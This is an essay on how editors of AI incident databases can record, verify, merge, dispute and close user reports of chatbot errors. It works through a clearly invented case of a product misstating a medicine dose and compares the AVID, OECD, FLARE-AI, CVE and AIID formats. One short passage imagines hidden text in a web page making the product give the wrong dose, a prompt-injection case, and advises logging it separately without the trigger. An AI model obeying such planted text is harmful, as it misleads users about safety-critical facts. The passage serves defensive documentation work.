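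If the first user in the medicine example saved all ten answers, the report of 3 March is at level 3. The second user's two wrong answers raise it to level 4, even though the failure rate was lower on 17 March. Nobody has yet confirmed the cause. A lone forger could reach level 3, since ten fake screenshots are hardly more difficult to make than one, but would need an accomplice or a second identity to reach level 4.

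Editors should rate each claim separately. In *State v. Smith*, the court established that the citations were fictitious, but the claim that AI produced them is only at level 1.

The level also has to appear alongside the form of proof, because a cropped screenshot and a full share link both count as "shown". If Product A's maker found the answer in its log, the report would stay at level 2 until someone repeated the failure, but hardly anyone could doubt that it had happened. Editors shouldn't rank reports by level alone, because a rare but serious failure may never be repeated.

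## From one user report to a database record: a worked example

Suppose that the first user in the medicine example posted this on 3 March (it is invented, like every other detail of the example below):

> Warning to parents! Product A just told me a teaspoon of kids' medicine is 15 ml. It's 5!! I asked ten times and it got it wrong six times.

The user attached a cropped screenshot of the question and one wrong answer. This is enough to warn other parents, but nobody could properly repeat the test from it, because the post doesn't give the plan, the model's label or the user's settings. The post also leaves out nine of the ten answers, so nobody can check the count, and it reaches only level 2 on the five-level scale.

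Here is the same report after an editor has asked the user for details and added the second user's reruns:

| Field | Entry (invented) | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | "How many ml is a teaspoon of children's medicine?" | User, by copying |
| Full output | All ten answers, including "A teaspoon is 15 ml." | User, by copying, or software |
| What counts as a failure | The answer says that a teaspoon holds 15 ml | User and editor |
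| Product and plan | Product A, free plan | User |
| Model label shown | "Standard" | User |
| Model that answered | Unknown | Software, if the product reveals it |
| Access route | Website, in a desktop browser | User or software |
| Time | 3 March 2026, 19:40–20:05 GMT | Software |
| Country | Ireland | User |
| Settings and memory | Memory on; standing instruction "keep answers short"; web search automatic | User |
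| Conversation IDs | Ten, not shown to the public | Software |
| Runs and failures | 10 runs, 6 failures | User |
| Reruns by others | 17 March: 10 runs, 2 failures | Editor |
| Evidence level | 4 (repeated independently) | Editor |
| Harm | None known | User |
| Cause | Not established | Editor |

A user can supply most of this without technical knowledge, but has to do it promptly, because few people remember a week later whether the memory feature was on. The definition of a failure is easy to leave out, but without it two testers could disagree about whether the same answer counts as one.

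A browser add-on could save each prompt and answer with the exact time and the conversation ID. A reporting button inside Product A would be better, because it could also attach the model version and settings that the user can't see. Majumdar writes in *What's New in AVID* that almost all of the AI Vulnerability Database's early contributors disliked filling in its long form. AVID now has a tool that drafts a report from a web address. Given a share link, such a tool could copy the prompt and answer, but share links leave out the settings and often the model, so the user would still have to add those.

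### What the published formats can hold

AVID, FLARE-AI and the OECD all have data formats that could carry parts of this record. In the OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 criteria that governments and others could use to make their reports comparable. They began with 88 criteria from four sources, including the AI Incident Database (AIID) and an OECD portal on product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 that they thought supplied essential detail.

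Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The system's name, its developer and the date are optional, so a parent could submit a valid report about "a chatbot" without naming Product A. Perset and colleagues let anyone who builds a form on the framework make more criteria mandatory. For chatbot failures, the first ones added should be the system's name, its version and the date.

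| Field in the record | AVID | OECD framework | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt and output | Free text or attached reference | Free text or supporting material | Free text or evidence file |
| Product | Name of the affected model or system | Optional | Required |
| Model version | No separate field | Optional, in the same box as the name | Separate entry in the sample report |
| Time | Date reported | Optional date of first known occurrence | Required |
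| Country | No field | Optional | Optional |
| Settings and memory | No field | No field | No field |
| Conversation ID | No field | No field | Optional |
| Runs and failures | Yes, as a metric | No field | Optional statistical evidence |
| Steps to reproduce | Free text or attached reference | Optional | Optional |
| Reruns by others | Separate linked reports | No field | No field |
| Evidence level | Four report types | No field | No field |
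| Harm | Impact section | Required | Required |

The AVID column draws mainly on the *auxiliary classes* page of AVID's documentation. AVID has the most obvious place for the first user's "6 of 10". One record from AVID (2026) has columns for the number of passes, the total number of attempts and the resulting score, so this test would appear as 4 passes, 10 attempts and a score of 40%.

AVID's *Base Classes* also sorts reports by how much quantitative evidence they contain. An "issue", which means something different in the AIID, is based on one or a few samples, and an "advisory" is based on several incidents. A "measurement" has data and a metric, and becomes a "detection" if a threshold or statistical test marks it as critical. The first user's screenshot would be an issue, and the full set of ten answers would probably be a measurement. But a thousand runs by one person would get the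 same label as a thousand runs by people who don't know each other, so a database would need a separate way to show independent repetition.

FLARE-AI identifies systems better than the other two, though its sample report names the system as "OpenAI (ChatGPT, API, Playground)". That entry combines three access routes, so a developer couldn't tell which one the reporter used.

All three formats could hold the missing details as free text, but software can't easily search or compare free text. The simplest remedy would be a block of fields that editors can repeat for every test: who ran it, when, by which route, with which settings and prompt, how many runs, and how many failures. The second user's results would then go in a second block of the same record.

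### Where the record would be accepted

These are the likely decisions if nobody acted on the wrong answer:

| Body | Likely decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An issue at most | Nobody relied on the answer |
| CVE Program | No number | The error has no security impact |
| FLARE-AI | Accepted as a hazard | The form covers every kind of flaw |
| AVID | Accepted as a report | Its scope includes closed assistants |
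| OECD's monitor | Nothing, unless the news covers it | It collects news articles |
| A monitor of wrong medical answers | One data point | The failure is within its scope |
| Product A's maker | Ordinary feedback | Security channels usually exclude false answers |

The AVID decision is the least certain. Majumdar lists mostly security records and automated tests as the sources of the 277 reports that came with AVID's latest rebuild, so a parent's report would be unusual. It also couldn't become an AVID "vulnerability" for now, because AVID is keeping all new submissions as reports until the field agrees on what an AI vulnerability is.

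The monitor in the table is hypothetical. The Loss of Control Observatory would exclude the medicine error because it is an ordinary mistake. A monitor that covered it should count the two users' tests as one failure with two sets of runs, because counting them separately would make Product A look worse each time someone reran the test.

### Changing one fact at a time

| Body | A parent gives 15 ml and the child falls ill | An outsider can trigger the error on purpose | The developer fixes it silently |
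|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident | Issue, until someone uses it against a real person | No change |
| CVE Program | No change | Possibly a number | No change |
| FLARE-AI | Real-world incident | Vulnerability | No change |
| AVID | Same report, with the harm added | Separate security report | No change |
| OECD's monitor | Incident, if the news covers it | Hazard, if the news covers it | No change |
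| A monitor of wrong medical answers | Same data point, marked as harmful | Separate data point | Later counts may fall |
| Product A's maker | Urgent safety report | Security report | May reply that it can't reproduce the error |

**The child falls ill.** The AIID's editors would date the incident to the day the child took the medicine, not the day of the post. A suitable title might be "Product A Reportedly Gave Parent Tripled Medicine Dose for Child, Who Fell Ill". If the child swallows 15 ml and is fine, the case is harder to classify. It would probably qualify as near harm if a poisons helpline sent the family to hospital in time, but not if the medicine is harmless at three times the dose, because the mistake could not readily have hurt anyone.

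**An outsider can trigger the error.** Suppose that hidden text in a web page makes Product A answer 15. The editor should open a new record for the attack, leave out the text that triggers the error, and link the new record to the first. The attack needs its own record because the first user got the wrong answer without any known attack.

If the developer fixes the failure silently, no database would have to reverse its decision, since the failure still happened on 3 March. The record should give the new count and date without crediting Product A's maker with a repair. Atherton and McGregor list a model update as one kind of response to an incident, but a response has to be a concrete action that someone took because of the event. If the maker announces nothing, an editor doesn't know why the answers improved, or even whether they did, because the two users made so few runs.

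### Linking reruns without merging causes

The second user's runs belong in the first user's record because the product, prompt and wrong answer are the same. The cause may have been different on the two dates, but a record of what users saw can include both tests either way.

Products B and C should have their own records, with links to show that people tried the same prompt. A report should also have its own record if Product A gave a different wrong figure, such as 7.5 ml, or if it answered 15 and cited a faulty web page, because those details suggest a different cause.

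AVID's structure would suit this, because it distinguishes a report, which covers one concrete occurrence, from a vulnerability, which is a recurring failure mode. In an early example, two reports of gender bias, measured in separate contexts with different data, both link to a single vulnerability. A database of user reports could likewise group its records under a neutral name such as "wrong teaspoon conversions". Placing records in the same group would mean only that the failures look alike.

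Even if someone confirms a shared cause and the records for A and B are merged, editors should keep the tests separate. If they added up the results, the record would show 13 wrong answers in 30 runs, and a reader could no longer see that Product A's count had fallen between the two dates.

When two records are merged, one of their numbers has to be retired. The CVE Program advises its numbering authorities to consider which number came first and which one people already use when choosing which to keep. It also lets them split a record that turns out to cover two problems. The AIID redirects a retired number to the record that replaced it, which is worth copying because old posts will still contain the retired number.

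### Closing and reopening a record

A database needs a status for failures that seem to have stopped. "Fixed" claims too much if all anyone knows is that recent runs went well. "Not observed since", followed by a date, is more accurate. Here is how the record's status might change over six months:

| Date in 2026 (invented) | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | First user gets 6 wrong answers in 10 | Open |
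| 17 March | Second user gets 2 wrong answers in 10 | Open |
| 10 June | Volunteers get 0 wrong answers in 300 | Not observed since 17 March |
| 2 September | Product A's maker announces a new model | Retest due |
| 4 September | Volunteers get 9 wrong answers in 300 | Reopened |

Closing a record takes many more runs than reopening it. The clean result in June suggests that the failure rate was below about 1%, which ten clean runs could not have shown. In September, the first genuine wrong answer was enough to reopen the record, and the other eight helped show how common the error had become.

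"Fixed" is appropriate if the maker or comparisons by outsiders identify the change that solved the problem. The CVE format already has a status, "unknown", for the many cases in between. Numbering authorities should replace it with "affected" or "unaffected" within a reasonable time, but the CVE Program accepts that a product may remain "unknown" permanently if nobody has investigated it.

When a fix proves incomplete, the CVE rules allow either a new number or the old one. For user reports, the old number is usually better. A parent who finds the error in September will search the database for the wrong answer the model gave, and can't tell whether it has the same cause as in March. If the maker later shows that the new model introduced a separate fault, editors can split the record.

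Retesting every record each month would be expensive. A sensible schedule would be to retest dangerous failures after each announced update, and occasionally in between because products also change without notice. Minor failures, such as a misspelt city name, could wait until someone reported them again.

### Marking a dispute

A dispute mark should say which claim is in dispute. Suppose that Product A's maker finds the wrong answers in its logs but blames the user's instruction to keep answers short. The maker has then confirmed the failure and disputed only its cause. The entry might read:

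> The cause is disputed. On 24 March, the maker attributed the error to the user's standing instruction. On 26 March, the user turned the instruction off and got 3 wrong answers in 10 runs.

The user's new test shows that the error can happen without the instruction, and readers can see the evidence for themselves. The maker may still be partly right, because the instruction could have made the error more common. The CVE Program's rules require its members to show the mark and the explanation wherever they display a disputed record. Websites that copy from a failure database should do the same.

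Suppose the first user admits to faking all ten answers. Editors should mark that test as withdrawn and give the reason. If they deleted it, people who found the original post would see no correction. The second user's 2 wrong answers in 10 would still count, but the record would fall from level 4 to level 3 because it would rest on only one person's runs. For incidents, Atherton and McGregor advise editors to revise a record when later reporting undermines its central claim, and to reclassify or remove it if the evidence no longer supports any role for AI.

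### Private details in shared conversations

A real conversation about a child's medicine might contain the child's name, age, weight and diagnosis. The parent may think of the post as a warning about Product A and not notice how much it reveals about the family. If the assistant has memory, its replies may also include details from earlier chats.

According to Longpre and colleagues, FLARE-AI scans free text for personal information, disguises reporters' identifiers, and can give incident databases only the public details while developers receive the full technical report. However, the sample file in their paper includes the reporter's email address in the author field. A user who downloaded a similar file and posted it online could publish an address by accident, so the public version should leave that field out.

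Conversation IDs need similar care because they let Product A's developer find the right log and probably also identify the account. A report with an ID may be anonymous to the public but not to the developer, and the form should explain this before the user agrees to send it.

Removing private details can also damage the evidence. If the original prompt included the child's name and weight, removing them may change how often it fails. The user can send the original privately to the developer, then run the shortened version ten times and publish it with its own failure count. For illegal images, child-safety experts similarly suggested to Longpre and colleagues that the evidence go to the proper authorities and a cleaned-up report go to FLARE-AI.

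If editors cut part of a conversation, they should mark the gap. Atherton and McGregor want sources preserved without silent rewriting, but they prefer to describe a harmed person by group when the name adds nothing. "A child in Ireland" would be enough here. If the family later asks for the conversation to be removed, the editors could delete the text and keep the product, date and count.

### Staged and coordinated reports

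Someone could stage the failure by planting the wrong figure in Product A's memory before taking the screenshot. The record includes the submitter's answer about memory and reruns by other people, which make staging harder to hide but don't rule it out, since the submitter can lie about the settings. An editor who has doubts can request a new test with memory off or ask Product A the same question from an unconnected account.

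Large numbers of reports are harder to judge. Suppose 30 accounts report within an hour that Product A answered "15 ml" in all ten runs. A rival's supporters may have organised the reports, or a popular post may have led 30 parents to try the question. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood a system, and suggested software that groups them by meaning instead of exact wording.

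Grouping similar reports would keep the queue manageable, but it can't separate honest reports from false ones. Good reruns use the same prompt and often get the same answer, so they look like duplicates. A filter that deleted near-copies would also delete the independent confirmation that the record needs. Editors should attach near-copies to the existing record and show their runs separately from runs that someone has checked.

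The editor can then ask volunteers to run a separate test. If they get 4 wrong answers in 100 runs on the same evening, the claim of 300 failures in 300 runs is very unlikely to describe what ordinary users were seeing. The 30 accounts might share an unusual setting or have been sent to a faulty server, so the editor should ask for conversation IDs before accusing anyone. Product A's maker could check the IDs, though it has an interest in finding the reports false. To get evidence that doesn't depend on the maker, the editor could run a few live tests in which account holders share their screens and ask a question the editor has just chosen.

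Honest users can also accidentally inflate a count. FLARE-AI can send one report to several databases, and a monitor that draws on all of them might count it several times. The sample file has a unique identifier, which would prevent this if every recipient kept it. Any database could also adopt a safeguard from the CVE rules and ask people whether they have already reported the problem elsewhere.
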